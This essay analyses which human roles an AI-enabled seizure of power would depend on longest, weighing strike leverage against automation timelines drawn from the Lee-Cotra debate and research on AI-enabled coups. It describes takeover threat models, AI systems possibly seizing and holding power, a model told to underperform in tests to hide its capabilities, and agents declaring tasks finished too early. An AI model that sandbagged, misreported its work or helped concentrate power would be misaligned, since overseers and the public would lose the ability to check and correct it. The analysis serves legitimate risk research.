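# Which human roles an AI-enabled seizure of power would depend on longest

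## What a seizure of power needs people for, and when a role amounts to a veto

In an AI-enabled seizure of power, a person or small group relies on advanced AI to take or keep control of a state by illegitimate means. This might be a head of state who removes the limits on the office, a group of officers, or the executives of an AI company. Most writing on the subject is about how to prevent such a seizure. A narrower question is which human workers the regime would depend on longest. Machines would take over some jobs sooner than others, and the workers the regime still needed might be able to bring it down by refusing to work. Researchers disagree about which jobs would give workers this leverage and how long it would last.

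### Why rulers have needed other people

The premise comes from *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote for the research institute Forethought. Today, they write, "even dictators rely on others to maintain their power". Armies need soldiers, governments need civil servants and economies need a broad workforce, so each group has some power over the ruler. Sufficiently capable AI would weaken that power, because the ruler could replace all these people with machines loyal to one person. Strikes and civil disobedience might then achieve nothing, and the ruler could even do without the allies who had helped with the coup.

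The idea that rulers depend on other people's cooperation is much older than AI. Gene Sharp, a theorist of nonviolent resistance, built his account of politics on it. In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, he held that rulers generate no power of their own and depend on the obedience of the population, of institutions and of "special personnel". *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, a review of his ideas, lists his six sources of power: authority, human resources, skills and knowledge, intangible factors, material resources and sanctions. It calls this a consent theory of power, in which passive acquiescence counts as consent. *Pillars of Support*, from the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict, gives everyday examples of what rulers cannot do by themselves, such as collect taxes, keep trains on time, manage ports, repair roads, train the police or milk a cow.

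*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about modern states, noting that even a totalitarian government needs human agents in its security apparatus, and that those agents can refuse an order. It also points to states that live on oil revenue instead of taxes, which depend less on their citizens and tend to answer to them less. These states are only a partial test of what happens when a government needs people less, because they still have to buy the loyalty of their soldiers and elites, and no state has yet been able to do without both taxpayers and troops.

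Much therefore depends on what "sufficiently capable" means. Forethought assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter for taking power, and that can also do physical work through robots able to fully replace soldiers and manual labourers. The three researchers cite a rough estimate by Benjamin Todd that a humanoid robot (a general-purpose robot with arms and usually legs, meant for workplaces built for people) costs about $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. They accept that full automation will not be immediate. That would leave a period in which a ruler has very capable AI but still needs people, and the premise alone does not establish the order in which the remaining jobs would go.

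### The work at issue

Eight functions cover most of what such a regime would have to keep running. The last column of the table below is a rough judgement based on the nature of the work, not on measurement.

| Function | What people do in it | When a regime would first feel their absence |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and administration | Draft orders, run ministries, collect taxes, pay salaries | Within weeks |
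| AI development | Train new models, find and correct faults in old ones | After months, since existing models go on running |
| Chip-making | Run fabrication plants and service the machines in them | After years |
| Data centres | Replace failed hardware, keep power and cooling working | Within weeks or months |
| Electricity | Staff control rooms, repair lines and substations | Within days or weeks |
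| Robot repair | Replace worn parts, free machines that get stuck | Within weeks or months, and sooner the more robots do |
| Transport | Drive lorries, load ships, trains and aircraft | Within days for food and fuel |
| Enforcement | Guard buildings, make arrests, disperse crowds | At once |

Planning, administration and AI development are mostly desk work, which software can take over without a body. The other six require at least some physical work, and they depend on each other. A data centre needs electricity, a power line needs a crew, the crew needs a truck and spare parts, and if robots replace the crew, something has to repair the robots. A regime could do without human labour entirely only if it had self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems with the machines and industry to maintain and copy themselves without human work. Without such AI, a group that does one part of this work has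 some leverage over the rest of the system.

### Seizing power, holding it for months, holding it for decades

Taking power requires surprisingly few people. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and Forethought notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when they could keep other forces from intervening. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explained why, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers do not want to kill their compatriots or end up on the losing side, so each acts on a guess about what the others will do. If enough of them believe the coup has succeeded, it will succeed. A minority can therefore win even if the majority privately dislikes the coup, as long as the majority does not intervene. The people who matter at this stage are enforcers (soldiers, police, guards and others who apply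 force for a regime in person), most of whom contribute by doing nothing, while closing every chip plant in the country that week would not affect the outcome.

An executive coup is a slower route, in which someone already in office packs the courts and the legislature and removes one check after another. Davidson's fullest example is Venezuela, which was a healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century and was widely regarded as authoritarian by 2020. In this kind of coup, seizing power and holding it overlap for years, and the would-be ruler needs officials, judges and party supporters from the beginning.

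Holding power for months requires cooperation from the rest of society. Davidson told AXRP about a military government in Ghana that eventually returned the country to more democratic rule. The soldiers still had the guns, but discontent had spread through so many parts of society that they could not make it function. Davidson inferred that a ruler with powerful enough AI systems might be able to replace the people whose cooperation Ghana's officers needed. This is a single case, told briefly, and he did not say whose refusal mattered most. It could have been clerks, dockers or many other groups. The case does show that a regime can keep control of the army and still be unable to run the country.

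Over decades, chips fail, transformers age, robots need parts, and the engineers who understood them retire. Forethought argues that coup leaders might stay in power indefinitely, with AI systems pursuing their goals far into the future and no human allies left to turn on them. Of the report's claims about what follows a coup, this is the most alarming and requires the most automation, since such a regime would have to make its own replacements for everything, including the machines used to make them. Chip-makers therefore matter far more to a regime that must last thirty years than to one that must last thirty days, but the longer regime also has far more time to train new people or build robots to replace them.

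### Why a job that stays human may carry no leverage

The people whose jobs are automated last will not necessarily be the last people with power. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* makes this point by asking what would happen if all the world's podcasters went on strike, and the answer is nothing. The essay discusses the economist Alex Imas's suggestion that durable human jobs will lie in a "relational sector" of therapists, personal chefs, fitness instructors, live performers and others, where customers are paying partly for the human being. Such jobs might outlast truck driving by a generation, but fitness instructors cannot halt an economy as truck drivers can.

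Some jobs on Imas's list are harder to dismiss, such as nursing and childcare, because the workers' absence would quickly hurt a great many people. But these workers have a veto only if the regime would fail without them, so their leverage depends on how much it still needs the people they care for. A ruler who no longer needs a healthy workforce can leave the hospitals shut for longer than any elected government would dare. The same is true of farm labour until the soldiers go hungry.

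A role's share of employment is also a poor guide to whether it amounts to a veto. In France, the essay's example, services make up roughly four-fifths of the economy, yet strikes in the remaining fifth can still paralyse the country. On this view, office workers have been protected all along by the power of truck drivers and dockers to strike. As the essay acknowledges, the argument is hard to falsify, because it allows politics to look normal until machines take over the last of the material work.

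### A test for a veto

A group has a veto if it can make a regime fail by withholding its work. This depends on three lengths of time, all counted from the day the group stops working.

- **Reserve time** is how long the regime can keep going without the group's work.
- **Replacement time** is how long the regime needs to replace the group with other people or with machines.
- **Holding-out time** is how long the group can keep refusing under hardship, bribery or threat.

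From the first day of the stoppage the regime is living on its reserves. It survives if new workers or machines arrive before those run out. It also survives if the strikers give in first. The group therefore has a veto only if

reserve time < replacement time, and reserve time < holding-out time.

Replacement time here means the time until substitutes do the job well enough to keep the regime in power, which may be well before they match the people they replaced. A ruler who expects trouble can also shorten it by preparing early, for example by stockpiling parts or training soldiers to drive trains. Kulveit and colleagues describe an opposing trend, in which firms and individuals invest less in learning a trade once people expect machines to take it over. If the machines then come late, fewer people will be able to act as substitutes.

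Businesses already use half of this test. The Conference Board's *Find the Weak Link in Your Supply Chain* describes how analysts remove one site from a model of a supply chain and calculate how long the firm could keep serving customers from stock and other sources. They compare this "time to survive" with the site's time to recover. If the time to survive is longer, losing the site poses no risk to the firm. Purdue University's *Predicting the Path to Supply-Chain Recovery* (2026) reports that David Simchi-Levi and a colleague used the method in February 2020 to correctly predict that shortages from the pandemic would force factories in the United States and Europe to slow or shut in mid-March. These models have no counterpart to holding-out time, because a flooded factory, unlike a person refusing to work, cannot be pressured by unpaid rent or threats to family.

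Organisation theory has another related account, in Hickson's *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations*, which explains a department's influence within a firm by how well it copes with uncertainty, how hard it is to substitute, and how central it is to everyone else's work. Difficulty of substitution corresponds to replacement time, and centrality is closely related to reserve time. This account also leaves out endurance, presumably because departments seldom have to hold out while cut off from supplies.

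### Two worked examples

All the numbers in these examples are illustrative.

Suppose a power grid develops ten faults a day, and its repair crews at full strength fix ten a day. Suppose also that the regime can survive a backlog of up to 200 unrepaired faults before blackouts bring it down. If every crew stops work, the backlog reaches 200 in 20 days, which is the reserve time. Full training takes three years, but a crash course might turn army engineers into passable substitutes in six months. The crews have savings and neighbours who will feed them, so they can hold out for 60 days. The regime would therefore fall before the crews had to return to work or the substitutes were ready, which gives the crews a veto.

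The crews can have a veto without all of them striking. If half stay at work, the backlog grows by five faults a day and the reserve lasts 40 days, which is within the 60 days the strikers can hold out. If 70 per cent stay at work, the backlog grows by three a day and the reserve lasts 67 days, by which time the strikers have given in. In this example, the crews keep their veto as long as more than a third of them stay out. They lose it if threats and bonuses bring everyone back after ten days, however long the training takes.

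Suppose chip-makers would take ten years to replace, twenty times as long as the grid crews, because so much of their skill comes from practice and isn't written down. If they strike, the chips already in the data centres keep working. If a tenth of those still working fail each year, and the regime can manage with half its original computing power, the reserve time is the *t* for which 0.9<sup>*t*</sup> = 0.5, or about six and a half years. Even with a generous strike fund that lasts two years, the chip-makers would give in more than four years before the regime ran short of computing power, so they have no veto despite being nearly irreplaceable.

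This result depends on what counts as failure. A ruler who only has to control a population can wait out chip-makers, but one in an arms race cannot. Suppose the regime starts with the same computing power as a rival state, the rival doubles its own every year, and falling below half the rival's level would be fatal. The ratio of the regime's computing power to the rival's is then multiplied by 0.45 each year. It falls below one half in a little over ten months, so the same workers with the same two-year fund now have a veto.

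The Conference Board's method was designed partly to separate the suppliers for which precise figures matter from those for which an error of 30 per cent changes little. In the basic version of each example, changing any one of the three times by 30 per cent does not alter the verdict, but a change of circumstances, such as mass arrests or a foreign rival, does.

### What the three times leave out

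Holding-out time treats a group as one person, but in practice thousands of people have to stop together, each unsure whether the others will. *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us* argues that power requires either violence or work, and that both require coordination. Medieval peasants grew all the food, which in principle gave them enormous leverage, but they were too poor, scattered and illiterate to use it. Soviet citizens could read and had telephones, and the essay suggests that surveillance and censorship kept them from organising anyway. AI would make this sort of repression so much cheaper that a state could assign a capable analyst to every inhabitant. A small trade whose members all know each other may organise more easily than a large one, but its members are also easier to arrest or bribe.

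How long a group can hold out also depends on where its members are. A regime can conscript, imprison or bribe workers inside its borders, which shortens the time they can hold out, but it cannot arrest a technician in another country. However, foreign workers seldom decide for themselves whether to cooperate. Their employer or government usually decides, and may accept a deal or give in to a threat that the workers would have refused. A foreign government might also give up its veto for a trade concession instead of using it to help the regime's subjects. Being abroad may protect workers only temporarily. Forethought warns that a coup in the country that leads in AI could end with its leaders in effective control of much of the world, which would put workers abroad within their reach.

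Finally, the group has to know that the regime needs it. Hadshar, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, worried that people may lose the ability to understand what is happening, because technology changes too fast or because powerful actors deliberately spread confusion. For example, Forethought describes how the leaders of an AI project could hide how capable their systems are, even by instructing a model to underperform in tests. Workers could then strike without knowing that machines were ready to replace them. A ruler might also persuade a repair crew that the robots were ready when they were not, and the crew would stay at work and never learn that it had a veto. A veto can also lapse without anyone in the trade noticing, because the work that shortens replacement time happens in training centres and robot factories that the workers never see.

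## The case that hands-on skilled work will be automated last

If machines take decades to learn some kinds of physical work, the people who do that work may keep a veto for that long. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers robots and self-driving cars, expects the wait to be very long. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026), he and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, debated when the world will have self-sufficient AI. Cotra thought it more likely than not within ten years. Lee put the chance at less than 10 per cent within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it will never happen.

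Lee expects AI to lack enough capable bodies, though he had said earlier that he would not be surprised if it had the necessary mental abilities within ten years. His forecast is for when the last human job ends in the chain from mining quartz to etching chips, so machines could take over any particular trade much sooner without proving him wrong.

### Hands and touch

Lee starts with the human hand, which has a great many touch sensors and can move very precisely. He says dancing is fairly easy for a robot because it is just physics, but picking something up without crushing it is harder because the robot has to apply exactly the right force.

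Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies have made vacuum cleaners, factory robots and warehouse robots, sets out this argument in much more detail in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025). A computer-controlled arm was already stacking blocks in 1961, he writes, yet the usual robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers of a type that dates from the mid-1960s. Nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for real industrial use. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, about 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long.

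Brooks doubts that more training data will soon solve the problem. AI learned to handle speech, images and text from recordings, after engineers had spent decades working out how to capture and transmit what people hear and see. No comparable way exists to record, store and play back touch. When he wrote, the robot makers Figure and Tesla were training humanoids on video of people at work, which leaves out most of what a hand feels. In a separate forecast, *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, he expects the dexterity of working robots to remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". Brooks has long experience but also a commercial interest, because his current company sells wheeled robots and investors have asked him why it doesn't make humanoids.

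Robots may not need a human sense of touch, however. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, pointed out that self-driving cars make up for the limits of cameras with lidar and radar, and that a robot hand might likewise combine pressure sensors with infrared. When a reader suggested something similar to Brooks, he replied that he was arguing against relying on ordinary cameras alone, not against such solutions. This is a much narrower claim than saying machines cannot learn manual work.

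A regime's robots would not have to match human hands either. The woman with numb fingertips did eventually light the match, and a robot that takes four times as long as an electrician may be good enough if there are plenty of robots. People can also change the task to suit the machine. Brooks notes that soft shipping packages developed alongside suction-cup grippers because the two work well together. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned machines with bigger knobs.

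### Robots that break down and spread slowly

Poor reliability is harder to work around. Lee contrasts a human body, which can work for decades and heals when cut, with a prototype that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repair after a few days. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week because an elbow motor has failed would not be worth buying. If a robot works 100 hours between breakdowns and each repair takes a technician ten hours, the owner has replaced 100 hours of a labourer's time with ten hours of a technician's, and now depends on the technician.

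Lee's other evidence is how slowly working robots have spread. About six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunch at four miles an hour. He wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots still aren't everywhere, even though he thinks the hardware needed no major breakthrough. He can't say exactly why, but guesses that the reasons are thin margins, maintenance and the work of making the robots more reliable.

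His second example is Waymo's self-driving cars. Ten years ago the software handled about 99 per cent of situations correctly, but it proved very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99 per cent. Brooks writes in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that he first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a motorway in 1987 and rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012. By mid-2026 Waymo had licences for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, and it still relied on customer agents, remote staff who can give a car commands, and gig workers who shut doors that passengers leave open. Lee estimates that once there is a humanoid prototype with all the abilities of a person, it would take another 10 to 20 years to produce the 100 million or billion robots needed.

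Office technology has spread slowly too. Feigenbaum and Gross (2022), in *Organizational Frictions and Increasing Returns to Automation*, studied the American telephone company AT&T, where operators once made up more than half the workforce. Mechanical call switching existed in the 1880s, but AT&T did not start installing it until the late 1910s and took decades to finish, because nearly every other part of the business depended on the operators.

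All of these companies were trying to make money. A ruler who feared a strike might pay for robots that lose money, and could ignore the regulators whose approval Lee lists as one cause of delay. The ruler would still have to build the factories and train people to repair the robots. The commercial record probably overstates how long a determined regime would need, but it is hard to say by how much.

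### Scattered sites and unwritten knowledge

Much of the remaining work is in awkward places. Lee mentions mines, forests, telephone poles and the crawl spaces where technicians connect fibre-optic cables. Even if a robot does 99 per cent of a task, someone has to be there to do the rest, so a regime that needs a mineral from Chile needs a person at the mine. It could not gather all its indispensable workers in one well-guarded town.

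Lee's last argument is about tacit knowledge, which workers gain from practice and which is not written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving behind the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan know very specific things, such as which settings a certain machine needs to avoid a certain fault. Lee admits that he does not know the industry well. Cotra replied that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, or that AI will rediscover it by trial and error.

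The thought experiment is also more drastic than a strike, because workers who refuse are still alive, and a regime can bribe or threaten some of them into coming back or teaching others. This would help the regime more if the knowledge is widely shared, since three people who understand a machine might all refuse, but three hundred probably wouldn't.

### How one task can control all the others

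Economists have a simple way of showing why a small amount of leftover human work could matter so much. Suppose that a regime relies on 20 tasks, and that each unit of output takes one unit of every task. Output is then the minimum over the tasks:

Y = min(x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>, …, x<sub>20</sub>)

Suppose production involves 20 tasks, and output equals the amount done of whichever task is done least. At first people do 100 units of each task a day, so output is 100. Machines then take over 19 of the tasks and raise each to 10,000 units. Output is still 100, because people still do only 100 units of the twentieth. If they halve their work, output falls to 50, and if they stop, it falls to zero. Whoever controls the last human task therefore controls all of the output. If output were instead the average of the 20 tasks, it would fall only from 9,505 to 9,500 when people stopped working.

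Real production lies somewhere between these extremes. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use a formula that covers the range. For 20 equally important tasks it becomes

Y = [(1/20) Σ x<sub>i</sub><sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>]<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. As σ approaches zero, output approaches the minimum. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, in line with a large body of estimates of how well machines substitute for labour. They also point out that the share of American business income going to computers has fallen from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent, even though computers have become far more powerful. This is what one would expect if computing is of limited use without more of everything else.

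The table shows the effect of a strike in the twentieth task while the other 19 each stay at 100.

| Work done in the twentieth task | Output if it is the minimum | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if it is the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | 50 | 92 | 97.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 35 | 95.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 95 |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between these workers and other inputs, is 0.3, a complete stoppage still brings output to zero, but a strike by half the workers reduces it by only 8 per cent. A ruler who kept a tenth of the workers at their posts would keep about a third of output. The estimates of σ come from gradual changes, and a sudden strike leaves less time to rearrange the work, so in the first weeks output might fall more nearly in proportion to the number of workers who stop.

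Other economists have reached similar conclusions through different arguments. In Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* (2026), a product's value depends on the quality of each task multiplied together, so doing one task at half quality halves the value of the whole product. Automating some tasks also gives a worker more time for the rest, which can make the remaining human work more valuable. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) adds that the order of the tasks matters, as well as how many AI could do. Jones, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), warns that damage to a single weak link can cause very large losses. His example is an attack by hackers, but a strike could have the same effect.

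The last tasks left to humans may still be automated eventually. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. His likely examples include energy, maintenance, logistics and policing. He proves that all bottleneck work is eventually automated if computing power grows without limit and AI can do every kind of work given enough of it. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, changes one assumption, so that physical work needs ten million times as much computing power as mental work. The bara change is based on Moravec's paradox, the observation that perception and movement, which people find easy, are harder for machines than chess or mathematics. In his example, computing power grows by about 22 per cent a year, and machines can take over mental work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92.

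The gap of 80 years depends heavily on those two numbers. A ratio of only 100 is also consistent with the estimates Bara cites, and it cuts the gap to 23 years. Keeping his ratio but doubling computing power every year also gives 23 years, and making both changes gives less than seven. Jones and Tonetti's results also vary widely, depending on the pace of automation. Their model produces explosive growth only once the last weak links are gone, which happens around 2060 if the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has. If automation follows its broader historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. The blogger Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), thinks even Jones's fastest scenario is too slow, mainly because automation will come earlier than Jones allows.

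### The last few per cent of a job

Lee expects machines to take over 95 to 99 per cent of most jobs and people to do the rest. He thinks companies will find it cheaper to combine a specialised robot with a person than to buy a humanoid that can do everything. The person might carry parts to the robot, repair it when it breaks or unload a self-driving lorry. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) supports this with a model in which the step from partial to full automation is disproportionately expensive, so partial automation is often the most common outcome.

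The workforce would shrink less than these percentages suggest. Imagine 1,000 mines with 100 workers each. If machines do 99 per cent of the work, the remaining work adds up to 1,000 full-time jobs. But one person cannot cover mines in both Chile and Finland, and each mine that runs day and night needs four or five people to keep one on site at all times, so the total would be 4,000 to 5,000. If cheaper production leads to more mines, the number would rise further.

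Lee guesses that an AI-run society would need tens of millions of people, though later in the debate he says it could be millions or hundreds of millions. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI also takes tens of millions. Nobody has counted, and she would like someone to, because a regime that needs only a few thousand people might get by with those who were willing to help or could be coerced.

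The workers' skill matters as much as their number. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* (2026) explains that automation can make a job harder to enter if machines take the routine parts, or easier if they take the expert parts. Almost anyone could do some of the jobs Lee mentions, such as carrying parts or unloading a lorry, so a regime could quickly replace people who refused. Others, such as repairing the robot, may take real training. Lee also accepts that AI could direct willing people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots can do everything. His prediction therefore implies that a regime would need many human workers for a long time, but not that they would need to be skilled.

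### Would refusal work?

Lee and Brooks's arguments about hands, breakdowns and slow growth all suggest that machines will be late. But these arguments address only part of the replacement time, because a regime can also replace strikers with other people. A robot's inability to climb a telephone pole does not help the technicians if soldiers can learn to climb it in a month. Tacit knowledge is different because, in Lee's thought experiment, the rest of humanity struggles as much as the machines do. This is his best argument for a veto, but also the one whose facts he is least sure of.

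Because the work is spread across thousands of places, a regime would have to find and guard replacements in all of them, but strikers would have to organise across the same distances. A strike at one mine also achieves little if other mines can supply the same mineral. In the 20-task example, everyone who does the twentieth task holds the leverage collectively, wherever they work.

The minimum model comes closest to showing that refusal would work, but it leaves out reserve time and holding-out time. It also counts every task in an economy, while a ruler may need far fewer to stay in power. Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century full automation* makes a similar point about economic growth, that extreme automation can have extreme effects without covering the whole economy. If a ruler can survive on six of the 20 tasks and machines do all six, the people who do the twentieth cannot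 stop the ruler by refusing to work, even if machines cannot replace them for 50 years.

Of the workers Lee describes, those who do repairs could most plausibly block a regime by refusing to work. A regime can stockpile ore, chips and spare parts, but it cannot repair faults before they happen. It can only keep spare machines, which will eventually break down too.

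## The case that no group of workers will hold out for long

Cotra expects machines to stop needing people far sooner than Lee does. She set out the idea of self-sufficient AI in January 2026 because she found "artificial general intelligence" too vague to forecast. Her test is whether a population of AI systems could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She thinks AI might pass this test within five years, and more likely than not within the ten years she gave Lee.

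Self-sufficiency is a demanding test. Just to keep running, the AIs would have to repair and eventually replace their hardware. To grow, they would have to run the whole supply chain from quartz mines to chip plants, and put up buildings and power stations for the new chips. If people still do the work of running a power station, the AI population is not yet self-sufficient, even if an AI could run the station through robots.

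No strike could stop the machines after that point, so no group of workers could have a veto beyond Cotra's date. Most groups would lose theirs earlier, because a regime only has to survive and can keep some people on its side. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and hold it while still relying on people for key physical tasks.

Lee's doubts are mostly about robot bodies. In her debate with Lee, Cotra replied that factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids a year, and that these are of little use mainly because their control software is poor. She expects physical work to follow the pattern of desk work. Programmers first automated arithmetic and chess one at a time, and then AI became able to code, converse and write essays at more or less the same time, once companies trained models on a very broad range of text. Cotra also doubts that regulation,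 habit or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the systems are capable enough, because AI companies like new technology and could take over suppliers that were slow to automate. She also allows for a route that doesn't depend on robots, in which AI systems direct laboratory work that produces tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves.

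### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

*Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) measures automation by what would happen to a sector's output if everyone in it stopped working. Workers also stop working in a general strike, so Cotra's three thresholds are easy to restate as claims about workers' leverage.

| Stage | Cotra's definition | Effect if everyone in the sector strikes |
|---|---|---|
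| Today | Machines produce nothing without people | Output stops |
| Adequacy | Machines can only just produce something by themselves | Output collapses, but not to zero |
| Parity | Losing the AI would do more damage than losing the people | Output falls, perhaps a long way |
| Supremacy | Removing the people would raise output | Output rises |

Farming is heavily mechanized but still at the first stage, because tractors and combine harvesters would stand idle without people. Chess has reached the last stage, because a human partner only slows a computer down.

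Workers could still have leverage after parity. Suppose that losing the AI would cut a sector's output by 90 per cent and losing the people would cut it by 60 per cent. The sector is past parity, but a regime that cannot survive on 40 per cent of normal output would still fall if the workers left. A regime that can survive on 5 per cent might be safe soon after adequacy. Adequacy could also go unnoticed, because nobody hands a sector over to machines that can barely run it. A strike might be the first trial, and neither side would know the outcome beforehand.

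Cotra applies the thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, chip plants, the makers of their equipment, power stations and everything else needed to build and run AI. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives her median dates for parity as early 2030 in research and mid-2032 in production. The post's own medians are early 2031 and late 2034, the second for a harder milestone that includes the ability to win wars. In April 2026, Cotra wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that she expected research adequacy within a couple of years, parity about two years later and supremacy within another year. She argues that by then AI systems could learn skills such as mining and electrical engineering from far less data than they need today, and that the remaining work would mainly be making enough robots and installing AI in enough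 places.

Her two medians are about two and a half years apart, but the typical wait between the milestones is probably shorter. Redwood Research explains that every stage has some chance of taking a very long time, and these chances add up, which pushes the later milestone's median out by more than the usual delay. For one pair of milestones, the Redwood author's medians are about 3.5 years apart, but the expected wait between them is around 1.75 years if the first comes before 2035. Chip and power workers may therefore have less time after AI research is automated than the gap between her medians.

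### Why desk work goes first

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar give several reasons why AI would automate desk work before physical work. Desk tasks vary less, especially within a field such as AI research, and they don't involve physical problems such as jams, spills and breakages. They also produce documents, meeting notes and screen recordings that AI can be trained on, whereas data on physical work is expensive to collect. Finally, a company can run millions of copies of a new model as soon as it has trained one, but would need years to build millions of copies of a perfect robot.

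The best evidence comes from the AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tries to improve on them by grading how much of the research AI does. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records for July 2026 and graded them on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August its model Claude led 26 per cent of the work, up from below 1 per cent in February. Leading meant roughly that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. Over 90 per cent of the work was at least a collaboration between people and AI, and none of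 it was fully autonomous. Claude did the grading, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but only a very large grading error could explain the change over six months.

METR, where Cotra works, studied the effect on progress by spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Its team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when the team includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders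 cannot check the reasoning.

If progress really has doubled, AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who did not work on the assessment, sets out the steps. Models improve through more computing power and through better algorithms. Suppose that both used to contribute equally and that computing power is growing no faster than before. Algorithms then have to improve three times as fast for the total to double, since 1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple formula where the two matter equally,

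rate of discovery = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

so three times the discoveries from the same computing power requires nine times the labour. Cotra's own range is four to nine. She raises it to about ten because researchers make the easy discoveries first and each new one takes more work. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve. The result is sensitive to the starting figure, however. With METR's 1.4 instead of 2, the first two steps give a little over three.

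Forecasters have responded by predicting earlier dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a superhuman AI researcher during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define this as roughly the point where a company would rather keep its automated researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. That is close to Cotra's parity, and about three years earlier than her median forecast for it. Cotra also thinks METR's result, taken at face value, points to much earlier dates than most outside researchers had projected. Her forecasts had already proved too cautious once. In January 2026 she guessed that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. By March, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), the estimate for the newest model had jumped from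 about five hours to about twelve, though with a very wide margin of error.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that delegating tasks to AI leads to replacing people. He points out that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers, and that the benefit to users remains unclear. He expects AI to take over whatever people can specify as a task, while people keep the work between those tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. The experiments at Redwood Research partly support him. AI agents completed what looked like three to twelve months of useful work on large software projects, but they set poor priorities and tended to declare themselves finished too early, and their judgement improved more slowly than their other abilities.

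This suggests that, within desk work, AI will replace people in software and cyber operations first, because it can test whether a program runs and keep trying until it does. Redwood Research found that AI is already quite good at discovering and exploiting security flaws by itself. Planning and senior administration depend more on judgement and should take longer, though there is much less evidence on them than on coding. But even if Narayanan is right about the work in between, a ruler might need only a few dozen trusted people to do it, and could probably find them. Clerks, programmers and analysts would then be unable to block a takeover by refusing to work, long before machines could do everything they do.

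The early replacement of AI researchers matters mostly because it would speed up the replacement of other workers. If machines can do the research needed to train robots to repair power lines, human line workers can be replaced sooner.

### How fast robots could multiply

In what they call a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar use two calculations to estimate that the number of robots in the world could double in about a year. They assume that cheap, abundant AI can control robots as well as people control their bodies, and that physical technology is otherwise the same as today's.

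The first treats American manufacturing as a machine for making more manufacturing. In 2022 it produced $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, such as buildings and equipment. If all of that value had gone into new capital,

doubling time = 5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2 years

Two things would make the true time longer. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and the calculation leaves out wages, which are very roughly half the cost of making capital. Davidson and Hadshar think that running factories day and night would more than offset the missing wages, and that better management by AI could cut the time by a factor of two to four. They therefore estimate a time of a year or less.

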